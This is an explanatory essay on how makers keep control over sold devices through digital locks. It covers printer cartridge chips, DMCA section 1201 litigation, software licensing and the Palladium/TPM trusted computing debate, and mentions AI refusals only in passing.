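# Who controls what a machine will do for its owner: from trusted computing to AI safeguards

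## How a maker can limit a machine after selling it

The maker of a product that contains software can keep some control over it after selling it. The maker can decide which programs a phone will run, which mechanic can fit a new part to a tractor, or which ink a printer will take. It enforces these decisions with a digital lock, a technical measure that stops people from using, copying or changing the product in ways the maker has not allowed. A lock that enforces a seller's terms on films, music, books, games or software is usually called digital rights management, or DRM. Buyers, rival firms, researchers and legislators have fought over digital locks since the late 1990s. Since 2023, users have had a related dispute with AI developers, who train and configure their models to refuse some requests.

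An ink cartridge for an HP home printer carries a small chip, which the printer checks before it prints. HP calls its version of this check "dynamic security" and tells customers that it blocks cartridges with chips from other firms. A refilled cartridge that keeps its original HP chip still works. HP also sends out new firmware (the software built into the printer) over the internet, and warns that an update may block "cartridges that work today". In 2016, an update stopped some cartridges "even if they had previously functioned", HP said in a statement. Fortune (2016) reported that HP's chief operating officer, Jon Flaxman, admitted the company had not been open enough and promised an optional update. HP continued the practice, and according to TechSpot, firmware it released on 29 January 2026 affected at least eleven models, including one introduced nearly nine years earlier.

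It is less clear how far other brands do the same. *Should You Update Your Printer's Firmware?* (Ortiz, 2026) collects complaints about Brother, Canon and Epson printers, but each comes from a single Reddit user. Tricia Judge, who heads the trade group for firms that refill and resell cartridges, says only HP routinely uses updates to lock cartridges out. The underlying technique has spread beyond printers. In *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of his textbook, the security engineer Ross Anderson counts "dozens of business sectors" that use cryptography to control accessories.

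### Four layers on one cartridge

A maker can enforce a limit of this kind through hardware, software, contract or law. Lexmark, another printer maker, tried all four. Chief Justice Roberts describes much of its approach in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017). Customers could buy a toner cartridge at full price without restrictions, or pay about 20 percent less and sign a contract. The contract allowed them to use the cartridge only once and barred them from transferring the empty cartridge to anyone but Lexmark. A microchip on the discounted cartridge prevented reuse once the toner ran out. The printer's software also used what *DMCA Used to Prevent Interoperation*, a Freedom to Tinker blog post on an earlier Lexmark lawsuit, calls a cryptographic "secret handshake", by which Lexmark printers and cartridges recognized each other. In that lawsuit,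 Lexmark sued a firm that had worked out the handshake, invoking section 1201, the part of a 1998 US copyright statute that forbids breaking digital locks.

Each layer partly made up for a weakness in another. The refilling firms found ways around the chip, and the contract did not bind them because they had signed nothing. In 2010 Lexmark therefore sued them for patent infringement, but it lost. The Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in a cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge, whatever the customer had promised. Lexmark might still be able to enforce its contract with the first customer, and the ruling did not stop it from fitting a better chip.

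The layers also work in different ways. MIT Technology Review's *You Bought It. Who Controls It?* (2003) distinguishes control by accountability, such as a police radar, from control by incapacitation, such as a speed bump. Contract and law work like the radar, since somebody has to notice the breach and go to court, and some offenders get away. Hardware and software work like the speed bump, by making the unwanted act difficult. The essay said technology makers were moving from the first kind of control to the second, but were unlikely to save on legal costs, because locks need laws against the tools that defeat them and somebody has to enforce those laws. A court can also consider an owner's reasons for a breach, while a technical restriction applies regardless of the reason, just as a speed bump slows an ambulance.

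### Keys the owner cannot read

The technical layers depend on keys, which are very long numbers. Encryption uses a key to scramble data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Signing proves where data came from. The maker keeps a private key to itself and builds a matching public key into every device. To sign software, the maker uses the file and the private key to calculate a short string of digits, the signature. The device uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the file. Nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one, so an owner can read every line of the checking program and still be unable to write software that passes the check. Secure boot applies this check at start-up, so the machine runs only software signed with a key it accepts.

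For a handshake, the device must hold a secret key while sitting in the owner's house, so the maker puts the key in a tamper-resistant chip at the factory. The chip calculates with the key internally and outputs only the results. In a typical handshake, the printer sends the cartridge a random number, the cartridge's chip returns an answer it could not have computed without the key, and the printer checks the answer. An eavesdropper gains nothing by recording the exchange, because the next random number will be different. The maker is keeping the secret from its own customer, whereas textbook cryptography usually concerns two parties keeping a secret from a stranger. The customer has the chip, as much time as he likes and perhaps a reason to open it.

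The same hardware can also work for the owner. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, another chapter of the textbook, describes the boxes in which banks keep the keys that protect customers' PINs. Early models had lid switches that cut power to the key memory when the box was opened, so a technician who changed the batteries erased the keys, and the bank's staff then reloaded them. The bank owns the box and controls the keys, which are protected from the technician, whereas the maker controls the keys in an ink cartridge. Chips of this general type are also found in bank cards, phone SIMs and, as the TPM chip, laptops, and in each case it matters who loaded the key and whom it is meant to guard against. Anderson reports that the best modules in banking and government withstand every known physical attack, but that many other devices on the market are insecure.

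### Owning, licensing and having an account

An old legal principle, however, limits a seller's control over goods after a sale. The Supreme Court quoted the English jurist Edward Coke, who wrote in 1628 that a seller's restriction on later resale "is voide" because it is "against Trade and Traffique". American law applies this principle to patents, as in the Lexmark case, and to copyright, where it is called the first-sale doctrine. Under section 109 of the copyright title of the U.S. Code (2021), the owner of a lawfully made copy may sell it or give it away without the copyright owner's permission. A seller can still set conditions by contract, but the House committee that reported the copyright bill noted that such conditions bind only the parties and are not grounds for a copyright suit. The justices illustrated why the principle matters with a shop that restores and sells used cars,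 an example SCOTUSblog highlighted. The shop can do business because it doesn't have to trace every company with a patent on some part of the car.

Ownership also brings the freedom to take a thing apart. The computer scientist Edward Felten calls this the freedom to tinker, which is the freedom to "understand, discuss, repair, and modify" the devices one owns. The case for it is partly economic. *You Bought It. Who Controls It?* describes farmers who jacked up a Model T, took off a wheel and used the hub to drive their machinery, none of which required Ford's permission.

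Software complicates this arrangement because running or repairing a device usually means copying its software, and the right to copy stays with the copyright owner. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2016 briefing *Repair, Modification, or Resale of Software-Enabled Consumer Electronic Devices*, section 117 of the Copyright Act lets the owner of a copy make the further copies needed to run the program. It also lets the owner of a machine copy the software by switching the machine on for repair. But "repair" means restoring the machine to its original specifications, or to changes authorized for it, so this provision does not protect the farmer with the Model T.

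The more serious difficulty is that the buyer may not own the copy. Many makers sell the hardware but only license the software, giving permission to use it on stated terms, and the first-sale privilege in section 109 does not cover anyone who holds a copy without owning it. In *Vernor v. Autodesk*, a firm had bought ten copies of a design program, later upgraded, and sold the old copies to Vernor, who put them on eBay. He won in the trial court but lost on appeal in 2010. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a user is only a licensee if the copyright owner specifies that it is granting a license, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable restrictions on use. A software company can meet all three conditions by drafting its terms carefully.

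It is uncertain whether the same reasoning applies to a refrigerator. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2017) noted that another appeals court, the Second Circuit, uses a different test of ownership. In 2016 the Congressional Research Service found that courts had not yet addressed whether reselling an everyday product with licensed software inside infringes copyright. It also cited the view that a software firm that tried to stop such sales would soon lose its customers. SEMA News (2017), the car-accessory trade's magazine, reported that the US Copyright Office had concluded that existing doctrines protected repair and tinkering well enough without a new statute. That may be right about copyright, but a lock built into a machine restricts its owner whether or not the maker would win in court.

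Defenders of licences argue that people should be free to pay less for fewer rights, as Lexmark's discount allowed. In *The End of Ownership*, Perzanowski and Schultz (2016) grant that such offers can widen choice, but they think the benefit is overstated and that the offers burden other people. They imagine a cheaper book licensed for reading on the beach but not in the bathtub. The buyer and the seller may both be content, but every other shopper must now read the small print to be sure of getting an ordinary book. They also argue that most buyers don't understand well what a licence takes away, which weakens the claim that buyers chose the bargain.

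In a dispute with a publisher, Amazon deleted copies of Orwell's *1984* from its customers' Kindle readers and refunded the price. The customers owned the devices, but under Amazon's terms the book was "licensed, not sold", and the Kindle's connection to Amazon let the company remove it. A determined owner can sometimes save or alter a licensed copy stored on their own machine. A hosted service runs on the provider's computers and the customer has only an account, so the provider can change or withdraw the service without touching anything the customer owns. Scholastic, which publishes children's books, began selling ebooks in 2012. Two years later it switched to a subscription that needed a live internet connection, and warned schools that they might lose books they had already bought. Most people use AI models as hosted services, so developers enforce their limits on machines that users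 don't control. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download and run them.

A buyer can be in all three positions with one product. The owner of an HP printer has bought the hardware, may have only a licence to the firmware, and may also have an account with Instant Ink, HP's ink subscription. Most HP printers let the owner decide whether to install an update, but an owner who joins Instant Ink must accept automatic updates.

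### Three questions to ask of a limit

Digital locks differ enough that a general verdict for or against them is not much use. Three questions help to tell them apart:

1. Whom does the limit protect?
2. Can the owner switch it off?
3. Who can check what it does?

HP answers the first question by saying that dynamic security protects the customer's experience, the integrity of the printing system and its own intellectual property. These aims can coexist, and the security argument has some merit, since a printer on a home network is open to attack. But the check depends on who made the chip, so it blocks harmless cartridges with non-HP chips as well as dangerous ones. This fits the aim of protecting HP's sales better than that of protecting its customers. Other limits more plausibly serve the owner, such as those that stop a thief from copying a bank card. Some, like the speed bump, protect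 people other than the owner.

The answer to the second question is often yes, but the owner has to give something up. An owner who declines HP's updates can keep using cheap ink but misses any security fixes the updates may include. Ortiz suggests updating a working printer only if connection or security problems appear. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, would accept more risk. He told PC owners to be glad their machines were insecure, because that let them break in and install what they wanted.

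When a cartridge stops working, the printer's owner has to take the maker's word for the reason. Checking can also run the other way, as in remote attestation, where a machine's security hardware sends a distant party a signed report of the software it is running. Outside bodies can do some of the checking for the buyer. The Global Electronics Council runs EPEAT, an environmental label for electronics whose December 2025 version includes a rule against blocking remanufactured cartridges. But makers have to apply for the label, and when TechSpot looked in March 2026, none of the 163 products registered under the new version was a printer. The rule is also not strict, since a maker can comply by selling remanufactured cartridges itself. "We didn't get it as airtight as we hoped," said Judge, whose members refill the cartridges.

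## The US ban on breaking digital locks (1996–2010)

Lexmark could use section 1201 against a rival's chip because Congress had protected digital locks separately from the works behind them. The idea came from two 1996 treaties of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. According to the Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the treaties oblige member states to provide effective legal remedies against circumvention, which means getting past a digital lock without the copyright owner's permission. The United States provided these remedies in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which contains section 1201.

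Copyright law already forbade piracy, but a Senate committee thought that copyright owners would not release their works online without stronger protection. A House committee wanted the law to protect access itself, partly because people borrow some works rather than buy them, as when they pay to watch a film once. Someone who bypasses the payment page and watches the film at home has not copied or sold anything, so copyright law alone might not cover him.

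The ban also had a practical purpose, which the legal scholar Wendy Seltzer (2010) explains in *The Imperfect Is the Enemy of the Good* with an imaginary film studio. The studio encrypts its film, but a buyer who received the key could copy the film as well as watch it. So the studio puts the key in the player instead, and must ensure that the player's manufacturer obeys the studio rather than the customer. To get the key, a manufacturer signs a licence that limits what its players may do and requires them to resist modification by their owners. Without section 1201, which lets the studio sue, a rival could extract the key and sell an unrestricted player.

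### The act and the tools

Section 1201 treats access controls, such as a password on a music service, differently from copy controls, which let people see or hear a work but stop them from copying it.

| | Access control | Copy control |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past it | Illegal, with exceptions | Legal, though copying the work afterwards may infringe copyright |
| Making or supplying a tool for it | Illegal, with fewer exceptions | Illegal, with fewer exceptions |

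Decrypting a Blu-ray disc to play it on an unauthorized device violates the ban on circumventing access controls, according to *Section 1201 of Title 17*, a slide presentation by the U.S. Copyright Office. Congress saw no need to ban circumventing copy controls, because copyright law already covered the copying that would follow. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if its seller markets it for circumvention. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act or device. Anyone who breaks the law willfully for profit risks a fine of $500,000 and five years in prison for a first offence.

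The statute, whose text appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, allows only narrow exceptions. A programmer with the right to use a program may break its lock to find out what an independently written program needs to work with it. He may make and share tools only for this purpose. An encryption researcher must have obtained the published work lawfully, must need to break the lock, and must first try to get permission. A court then considers the researcher's training, whether he told the copyright owner what he found, and whether he published it in a way that helped infringers. A security tester needs authorization from the owner or operator of the computer. A library may break a lock only to decide whether to acquire the work, and only if it cannot reasonably get an identical copy in another form.

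This list does not include fair use, the doctrine that lets people use copyrighted material without permission for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and teaching. Section 1201 preserves fair use as a defence to copyright infringement, but the Copyright Office took the view in 1998 that fair use does not excuse breaking an access control. In *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Pillard (2024) gives the example of a director who wants to use real footage of the September 11th attacks in a drama. The director may break the law by unlocking the recording, even if her use of the footage is fair.

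### Exemptions for three years at a time

While Congress was drafting the act, critics warned that it could create a "pay-per-use" society. In response, Congress added a procedure meant as a "fail-safe". Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides which users the ban is preventing, or is likely to prevent, from making lawful use of some class of works, and exempts those users for that class for the next three years. The head of the Copyright Office makes a recommendation to the Librarian after consulting the Commerce Department. The Librarian weighs the effect on teaching, research, criticism and preservation against the effect on the market for the works. According to the IT Law Wiki's *DMCA Exemptions to the Prohibition on Circumvention*, people who want an exemption bear the burden of proof. People have since asked for exemptions to unlock phones, repair machines and study AI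 models.

Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, looks for security flaws in products such as car anti-theft systems and reports them to the manufacturers. He asked for an exemption in the 2015 round, found the result too narrow, and got what he needed in 2018, a long wait when criminals may already be using the flaw being studied. Pillard points out that the procedure does have one advantage over fair use, which is that people know in advance what an exemption allows. A court decides whether a use was fair only afterwards, case by case.

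A more serious weakness is that an exemption lifts the ban on breaking a lock but not the bans on tools for breaking it. A teacher with an exemption can legally decrypt a DVD to show a clip, but a company that sells her a program to do it may be breaking the law. The exemption is therefore most useful to people who can write their own tools, which most teachers cannot do.

### DVDs, digital music and e-books

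The film studios brought the first major case. They had encrypted DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS). In 1999, programmers reverse-engineered a software player and wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypted the films. The studios sued people who had posted DeCSS online or linked to sites that offered it, including Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine. CSS was plainly a weak lock by then, but according to the Second Circuit, the trial judge rejected as "spurious" the claim that it did not effectively control access. The judge reasoned that a law covering only successful locks would protect copyright owners only when they didn't need it.

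Corley also argued that publishing code is free speech. Judge Newman (2001), writing for the appeals court, agreed that a program is speech, but held that it also has a nonspeech element because a computer can run it. Since the order against Corley concerned what DeCSS did rather than any idea it expressed, the court applied only a moderately strict constitutional test and upheld the order. The court added that fair use had never guaranteed anyone a copy in the original format.

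Two other disputes never produced a ruling on what the law meant. In 2001, Edward Felten and his colleagues withdrew a conference paper on how they had defeated locks for digital music. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* recounts that Felten had been threatened with liability under the act if he presented his findings. He presented the work at another conference later that year. In the summer of 2001, the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer whose employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's e-books. He spent several weeks in custody. Prosecutors later dropped the case against him and tried the company, which a jury acquitted in 2002.

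### Must circumvention lead to infringement?

Manufacturers of household goods soon tried to use section 1201 against their competitors. Chamberlain made garage-door openers with a "rolling code", meant to defeat thieves who record a remote's signal and replay it. The remote sent an identification number and a counter value that changed with every press, and the opener accepted only values within a certain range ahead of the last one. The opener could also reset its counter to match the remote's if the two fell out of sync.

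Skylink sold a universal remote, the Model 39, that exploited this reset. The Register explained that the remote sends the same three values at every press. The first is arbitrary, the second lies outside the window around the first, and the third is the second plus three. This sequence makes the opener reset its counter and open the door. The identification number must still match, and the homeowner has to program the remote into the opener beforehand, so a burglar could not get in just by buying a Model 39.

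Chamberlain claimed that the rolling code controlled access to the copyrighted program in its opener, and that the Model 39 was therefore an illegal tool. It also made a security argument. *Chamberlain Appeals Landmark Technology Ruling*, from the door makers' trade association DASMA, reports that a company spokesman expected Skylink's victory in the trial court to weaken rolling-code security. The concern had some merit, because a remote that sends the same values every time loses much of the rolling code's protection against recording. But the added risk fell mainly on the homeowner who chose to use such a remote.

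*Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* (Jeweler 2004) describes how the courts ruled on the claim. The trial judge found that Chamberlain had implicitly authorized other remotes, because it had never told customers to use only its own and universal remotes had long been common. Under that reasoning, a manufacturer might win a later case by printing a restriction on the packaging. On appeal, the Federal Circuit went further and held that the seller of a tool is liable only if the access the tool provides is reasonably related to a right that copyright protects. Opening one's own garage does not infringe copyright. Otherwise, the judges wrote, any manufacturer could add "a single copyrighted sentence" to a product, protect it with trivial encryption and shut out competing accessories.

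Lexmark lost the same year on different grounds. Static Control Components sold a chip that imitated the handshake between Lexmark's cartridges and printers. A trial court had ordered the company to stop, but the Sixth Circuit reversed the order. It found that one of the two Lexmark programs at issue, which estimated how much toner was left, was probably too simple for copyright. The handshake did not control access to the other program, because anyone who bought a printer could read it directly from the printer's memory. The judges compared the handshake to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has none. Lexmark could get around this ruling by encrypting the program. To address that problem, Judge Merritt proposed in a separate opinion that a manufacturer should have to show that a tool for bypassing its lock supports piracy.

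In 2010 the Ninth Circuit rejected the requirement that circumvention be linked to copyright infringement. MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft so that users could skip the tedious levels. Blizzard introduced Warden, a program that scanned players' computers and disconnected anyone using such software, and MDY redesigned Glider to avoid detection. The court held that players who used Glider broke their contracts with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. It still held MDY liable, because Glider circumvented Warden, which controlled access to the live game on Blizzard's servers.

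The two courts disagreed about whether Congress had created a new right. The Federal Circuit thought Congress had only added a new way to sue over conduct connected with infringement. It pointed to the clause that preserves fair use, which would mean little if a copyright owner could lock up a work and forbid every use. The Ninth Circuit thought Congress had created a new right. It noted that only the ban on tools for breaking copy controls refers to "a right of a copyright owner", while the access provisions refer to a protected work. It also argued that Congress would not have needed the exemption procedure if circumvention without infringement were already legal, and that requiring infringement would leave a streaming service without a remedy against people who watch without paying.

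The Ninth Circuit's reading fits the words of the statute better. But it can also help a manufacturer of garage doors, though the congressional committees had illustrated the problem with films, books and passwords. A company in Skylink's position that was sued there would need another defence. It could argue that the manufacturer had implicitly permitted other remotes, or that the manufacturer's customers could already read the program, as in Lexmark's case. It could also invoke antitrust law, because the court left open how that law applies when the owner of a lock uses it against a competitor. The disagreement remained unresolved in 2024, when Pillard noted that no other appeals court had adopted the Federal Circuit's reading, though her own court took no position.

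### Locks in every device

Section 1201 punishes people who break locks, but it generally does not require manufacturers to build devices that respond to them. Video recorders are an exception. From 2000, new VHS machines had to respond to a copy-control signal by refusing to record or by producing a distorted picture. The same provision barred copyright owners from using the signal to stop people recording ordinary broadcasts.

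In 2002, Senator Fritz Hollings introduced a much broader bill, which would have required anti-copying technology in every "digital media device". Felten published a list of products the bill would have covered, which Seltzer says included baby monitors and Big Mouth Billy Bass, a talking toy fish. The film studios backed the bill, much of the computer industry opposed it, and it never passed. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then adopted a narrower rule for digital television, which would have required receivers to check for a marker in the broadcast, called the broadcast flag, and apply the copying limits it signalled. Library groups and others sued, and in 2005 a federal appeals court struck down the rule because Congress had not given the FCC power over what a receiver does once the broadcast is over.

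Film companies, music companies and publishers were the most consistent supporters of legal protection for locks. Electronics makers had mixed interests. Those that had signed the studios' licences could benefit from a law that kept out unlicensed newcomers, but few wanted the government to design their products. In the garage-door case, *Brief Amicus Curiae of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (Band and Schruers, 2004) supported Skylink on behalf of a group of technology companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) case archive lists a brief from Consumers Union on the same side. Librarians and law professors had objected to the expansion of copyright, and programmers wanted to write their own players. This loose coalition did better against mandates than against section 1201, probably because a mandate imposed an immediate cost on large manufacturers, while the ban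 mostly affected individuals and firms that did not yet exist.

Those missing firms are Seltzer's main concern. Record companies had sold music on unencrypted CDs since the early 1980s, and anyone could build a new kind of player without asking them. Small companies did so, and users wrote features, such as audio recording on the iPod, that companies later sold. DVDs were locked from the start, so anyone who wanted to build a new kind of DVD player needed the studios' permission. The comparison suggests that locks kept new firms out, though films and songs differ in other ways, and the record companies regretted releasing their music without locks.

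### The free-speech challenge

In 2016, Green and an inventor, Andrew "bunnie" Huang, sued the government to have section 1201 declared unconstitutional. Huang wanted to sell a device that would let people save and edit high-definition video streams, for instance to show a presidential debate beside a commentator's live blog. In 2022, an appeals court refused to protect his plan from the law, because the device would have defeated almost every system that protects streamed video. The plaintiffs then dropped the claims about their own activities and asked the courts to strike down the law for everyone, which lawyers call a facial challenge.

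EFF (2023), which represented the challengers, argued that the law burdens a vast amount of lawful speech and that the Librarian acts as a censor, deciding in advance who may speak. Repair, consumer and open-source groups supported the challenge. On their behalf, Duan (2023) argued in *Brief of Public Knowledge et al. as Amici Curiae* that companies often invoke section 1201 for reasons that have little to do with copyright. Book publishers and the bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption sided with the government.

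The appeals court in Washington rejected both parts in August 2024. To strike down a law for everyone, a court must find that its unconstitutional applications are far out of proportion to its legitimate ones. Pillard found that the plaintiffs had not plausibly identified even one unconstitutional application. In her view, circumvention is conduct, much like trespass, and much of it has nothing to do with speech, such as repairing a smart alarm clock. She also reasoned that the right to speak does not include a right to the best available copy of someone else's work, since a teacher can play the DVD in class and a filmmaker can license a clip or record the screen. She rejected the censorship argument because the Librarian's exemptions cover all kinds of circumvention and are more like building permits than parade permits.

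These alternatives answer the filmmaker's argument better than the security researcher's, because filming a screen cannot reveal a flaw in a car's software. Pillard left people like the researcher free to argue that the law is unconstitutional as applied to them, or that the Librarian refused an exemption because of what they wanted to say. The owner of the alarm clock cannot make either argument, because under Pillard's reasoning a repair is not speech. He relies instead on an exemption the Librarian has granted for repairing such devices, which lapses after three years unless the Librarian renews it.

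## Palladium and the security chip in the PC (1999–2006)

DeCSS had shown the film studios that DVD player software was not secure on a personal computer, because the computer's owner could take the program apart. From 1999, several of the largest computer companies planned to add hardware to the PC that would protect programs and data from tampering and let a remote party check what software the machine was running. The companies presented this as a defence against viruses and thieves, but critics pointed out that it could also protect a program from the computer's owner.

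Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Compaq and Hewlett-Packard founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance in October 1999, according to Hinde's master's thesis, *Trusted Computing* (2004). The alliance wrote a specification for a cheap security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Intel had already drawn public hostility by giving its Pentium III processors serial numbers. Anderson's *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions*, a web page first published in 2002, suggests that this reaction led Intel to form a consortium and "seek safety in numbers".

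Microsoft's project began separately. Steven Levy revealed it in a June 2002 Newsweek article, which Johnson (2002) copied to a mailing list in *Here It Is*. In 1997 Peter Biddle, who handled Microsoft's relations with the DVD industry, started looking for an answer to Hollywood's fear of copying. He and two colleagues, Paul England and John Manferdelli, worked on it in time taken from their regular jobs. Microsoft made the project official in October 2001, under the code name Palladium, and by then hoped to use it more widely. Bill Gates told Levy that the team had started with music but found that "e-mail and documents were far more interesting domains". For example, the sender of an email could prevent people from forwarding it, or the author of a document could make it unreadable after a week.

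Microsoft (2002) confirmed in an interview with Manferdelli that Palladium grew out of work on protecting online films, but said that it was separate from DRM. Critics pointed to a Microsoft patent on a "digital rights management operating system". Hinde quotes its statement that a computer's legitimate user can be "an adversary of the data or content provider". Young (2002), in *Pointers to Palladium Patent*, passed on an objection from John DeTreville, one of the inventors, who wrote that neither he nor his co-inventor Butler Lampson was a Palladium programmer. But Lampson helped write the technical account of the system that Microsoft's engineers published a year later.

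### The four functions

Palladium would have divided a PC in two. Windows and all existing programs would run as before on what Microsoft called the left-hand side. On the right-hand side, a much smaller operating system, the nexus, would run programs written specially for it. *A Trusted Open Platform* (England, Lampson and colleagues, 2003) explains why Palladium did not try to secure Windows itself: a mass-market operating system contains tens of millions of lines of code, which change frequently, and a single error can defeat its protections. Four functions would protect the right-hand side.

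The hardware would give a program memory that no other program could read or change. Even a virus that had taken over Windows could not read a password held there.

Under Palladium, the keyboard would encrypt each keystroke, and only the right-hand side could decrypt it, so spyware in Windows could not record what someone typed. Similar protection for the screen would stop a program from copying what the user saw or covering it with a false message.

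**Sealed storage.** A PC usually keeps the keys to private files on the same disk as the files. In *Trusted Computing*, a 2003 paper for the EFF, Schoen repeats a comparison of this to leaving a safe's combination in the same room as the safe. Sealed storage lets only one program on one machine read the data. It identifies the program by its measurement, a short number produced by a hash, which is a calculation that works on a file of any length. Changing one bit of the file changes the measurement completely, and nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same measurement.

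To seal a secret, a program gives the system the secret and the measurement of the program allowed to read it, normally its own. The system adds the measurement of the program that made the request, encrypts everything with a key held in the machine, and returns a file that can be stored anywhere. When a program asks to unseal the file, the system checks that the file is unaltered and that the program's measurement matches the permitted one. Otherwise it returns an error. Schoen gives the example of a private diary. The SirCam worm emailed people's files to strangers, but a stranger who received a sealed diary could not read it.

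Updating a program also changes its measurement, so an update could cut users off from their own data. England and colleagues therefore let the old version reseal its secrets for the new one. An administrator could type in the new measurement, or the old version could accept a statement signed by the developer. If it relies on the signed statement, the developer decides which programs get access to the user's data.

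**Remote attestation** lets a program prove its identity to another computer. The machine holds a private signing key, and a certificate authenticates the matching public key. The hardware uses the private key to sign the program's measurement together with a message from the program. The other computer checks the signature and decides whether to accept the program. It can first send a random number to include in the message, as a printer does with a cartridge. In an interview published by Microsoft (2003), the company's architect Bryan Willman compared attestation to a notary, who confirms who signed a document without judging whether the document is any good.

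### Why a changed program cannot hide

An operating system can measure the programs it starts, but an altered operating system could lie about itself. The TPM chip deals with this by keeping a record in registers, small memory slots that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only send the chip a measurement, and the chip then calculates:

new register value = hash(old register value ‖ measurement of the next program)

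The sign ‖ means the chip joins the two numbers end to end before hashing them. Each program measures the next one and sends the result to the chip before handing over control.

Suppose a PC starts its firmware, then a boot loader that finds the operating system on the disk, then the operating system itself. Their measurements are F, B and S. A small piece of fixed code measures the firmware first. An attacker then replaces the boot loader with an altered one, whose measurement is B′.

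| Program measured | Normal start-up | Start-up with the altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | R0 = 0 | R0 = 0 |
| Firmware | R1 = hash(R0 ‖ F) | R1 = hash(R0 ‖ F) |
| Boot loader | R2 = hash(R1 ‖ B) | R2′ = hash(R1 ‖ B′) |
| Operating system | R3 = hash(R2 ‖ S) | R3′ = hash(R2′ ‖ whatever the altered loader sends) |

The unaltered firmware records B′ before the altered loader starts, so the loader cannot prevent the entry. Once it is running, the loader can send a false measurement of the operating system, such as S for a version it has tampered with. But the register now holds R2′ instead of R2, so sending S does not produce R3. To produce R3, the loader would have to find a number X for which hash(R2′ ‖ X) equals R3, and nobody has a practical way to do that. Restarting the PC clears the register, but it also makes the firmware measure the loader again.

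The chip lets the altered loader run, whereas secure boot would block it. Safford's *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002) explains that a PC can seal data to a register value, so that the chip will not unseal the data after an altered start-up. Attestation can report the register value to others. The method is limited because it relies on the fixed code that takes the first measurement and measures a program only as it starts. An attacker who exploits a bug in a running program therefore leaves the record unchanged.

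### A website that accepts one browser

Schoen thought all four functions could improve security, but he objected to how attestation worked. One of his examples was a website that serves only people who use an approved browser. In 2003, some banks said they required Microsoft's browser, but customers could set another browser to identify itself as Microsoft's, and the banks could not tell the difference.

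With attestation, the site sends the visitor's computer a random number and asks for a signed report. If the visitor is using the approved browser, the report contains the right measurement and the site sends the page. If she uses a rival browser, or alters the approved one to skip advertisements, the measurement is different, and she cannot forge the signature on a false report. She can refuse to send a report, but the site can then refuse to serve her. Supporters stressed that attestation was voluntary, but she would have little choice if her bank required it.

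Schoen proposed a feature he called owner override, which would let an owner who was physically at the computer make it sign a report describing whatever software she chose. The visitor with the rival browser could have her machine report the approved one, and the site would send the page because the signature was valid. If a virus altered her browser without her knowledge, she would have no reason to override the report, so it would reveal the change and her bank could break off the connection. A company that owns its employees' computers would hold the override itself, so it could still control what they ran at work.

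Owner override has drawbacks, and Schoen listed several of them. A game company could not use attestation to keep out cheats, and a scientist could not be sure that volunteers' computers had run a calculation as instructed. An honest owner can no longer prove that she has not altered her software. Roger Needham, who directed Microsoft's research in Europe, pointed out that society sometimes wants to constrain an owner, for instance to stop him from turning back his car's odometer before selling the car. Owner override works well against a website that dictates someone's choice of browser, but on an odometer it would help the seller cheat the buyer.

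### Microsoft and its critics

Microsoft's main defence was that Palladium would take nothing away from users, who could turn its services off and choose who received attestations. *New Palladium FAQ available* (AARG!Anonymous, 2002) reproduced some of the answers to common questions that Microsoft published in August 2002. In them, the company said that Palladium could not block other software from running and had no features that would make it easier to find or delete unlicensed programs. Microsoft also promised to publish the source code of the central component. Willman argued that attestation could also protect customers. For example, a shopper could send her address to a program that she knew would print a label and then delete the address.

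Biddle said on a cryptography mailing list that he did not believe a Palladium PC would stop people from doing anything they could already do. In *dangers of TCPA/palladium*, Back (2002) replied that this was a tautology, because the PC could still run all the old software. He thought people should ask whether programs written for Palladium could stop owners from doing things that ordinary programs allowed. Such a program could keep its file format secret from competitors or hide from the owner what information it was sending out. Back also thought Biddle's good intentions were irrelevant, since commercial and legal pressure could later change how Microsoft used the system. His argument was stronger than the rumour that Palladium would ban unapproved software.

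In the revised version of his page, *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) was most concerned about competition. He imagined a law firm that wanted to replace Microsoft Office. In 2003 it only had to install the new software, train its staff and convert its files. But if a thousand clients had sent it protected documents, it would need permission from each of them to move the files. Microsoft could then raise its prices, knowing that the firm would probably not leave. Anderson noted that many countries let programmers reverse-engineer a competitor's file format, but this right would be little use without the decryption keys.

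Anderson also predicted remote censorship. The cryptographer Lucky Green had described a "document revocation list", which a word processor would download and use to refuse to open banned files. If an owner removed the check, the altered word processor could no longer unseal her documents. Anderson expected courts to use such lists first against child pornography, then in libel cases, and he feared that dictators would eventually use them against dissidents. Microsoft denied that Palladium contained anything of the kind. According to Hinde, Schoen thought both sides were right, because Palladium did not include such a list but a software company could build one on top of it.

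Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called the plan "treacherous computing". In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he imagined an employee who receives an illegal order by email and cannot show it to a reporter, because the reporter's computer refuses to open it. He granted that the technology had good uses but considered them minor. He also doubted that it would stop viruses, since they could still attack existing programs, which would continue to run. This was a fair answer to Microsoft's early publicity, though sealed storage could keep a virus from reading some of the user's data. Stallman called for organized opposition because he thought people could not protect themselves by refusing individually. If everyone else used documents that only trusted computers could read, a person who held out would be cut off.

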